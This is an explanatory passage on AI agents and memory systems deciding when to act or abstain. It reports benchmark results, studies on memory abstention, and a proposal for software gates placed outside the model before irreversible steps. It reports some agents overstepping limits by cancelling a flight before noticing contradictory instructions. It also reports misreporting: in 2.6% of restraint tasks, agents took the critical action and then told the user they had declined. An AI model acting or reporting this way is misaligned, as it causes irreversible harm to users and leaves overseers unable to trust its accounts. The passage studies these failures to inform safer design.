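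The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. Models that were better at acting were not generally better at declining. Newer models available by the end of 2026 may do better, but greater skill at completing tasks is not a reason to expect it.

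Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28%. In one such task, a file's metadata dated a policy to 2024, but the official register dated it to 2025. Such conflicts are a serious problem for any design that retrieves widely and leaves the reader to weigh the results, since the reader will often see records that disagree. Among the tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already seen it in a tool's output, so finding the conflict wasn't the main obstacle.

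Some agents declined only after causing harm. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for restraint, the agent took the critical action and then told the user that it had declined.

A memory system can be accurate overall and still give wrong answers when it should decline. In Spencer's comparison, the most accurate system made the fewest errors, but 93.9% of them were specific wrong answers instead of admissions that it didn't know. For the least accurate system, the figure was 62.7%. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *MemTrace* that systems which safely abstain when evidence is missing don't necessarily correct a question that assumes something false. They also found that when systems failed, the evidence was retrievable ten times as often as it was missing, so a wider search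 would not have helped in most cases.

An agent can also carry on without a doubtful record. *Learning When to Remember* (2026) tested a controller that makes this choice for a coding agent. Without that option, the controller had to commit in every unclear case, and the rate of wrongly inserted memories rose from zero to 17.5%. Leaving a record out suits a lesson that merely saves time, but not a rule such as the number of reviewers a deploy needs, because the assistant can't approve the deploy safely without knowing it.

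When software decides whether to abstain, its rule should depend on the kind of information. In *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026) found that applying one confidence cut-off to all new memories reduced coverage by about 15 points. Applying a cut-off only to statements about a user's values and beliefs reduced coverage by about 2 points and left fewer unsupported memories in the store.

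The most serious actions are safest when software outside the language model decides whether they go ahead. Before letting the deployment assistant's release command run, the software can query the live reviewer setting and count the approvals. If the query fails, the software holds the release and sends an engineer both reviewer records with their dates. The check has to come before the first irreversible step, because an agent that stops halfway through a release may leave the service worse off than if the release had never started.
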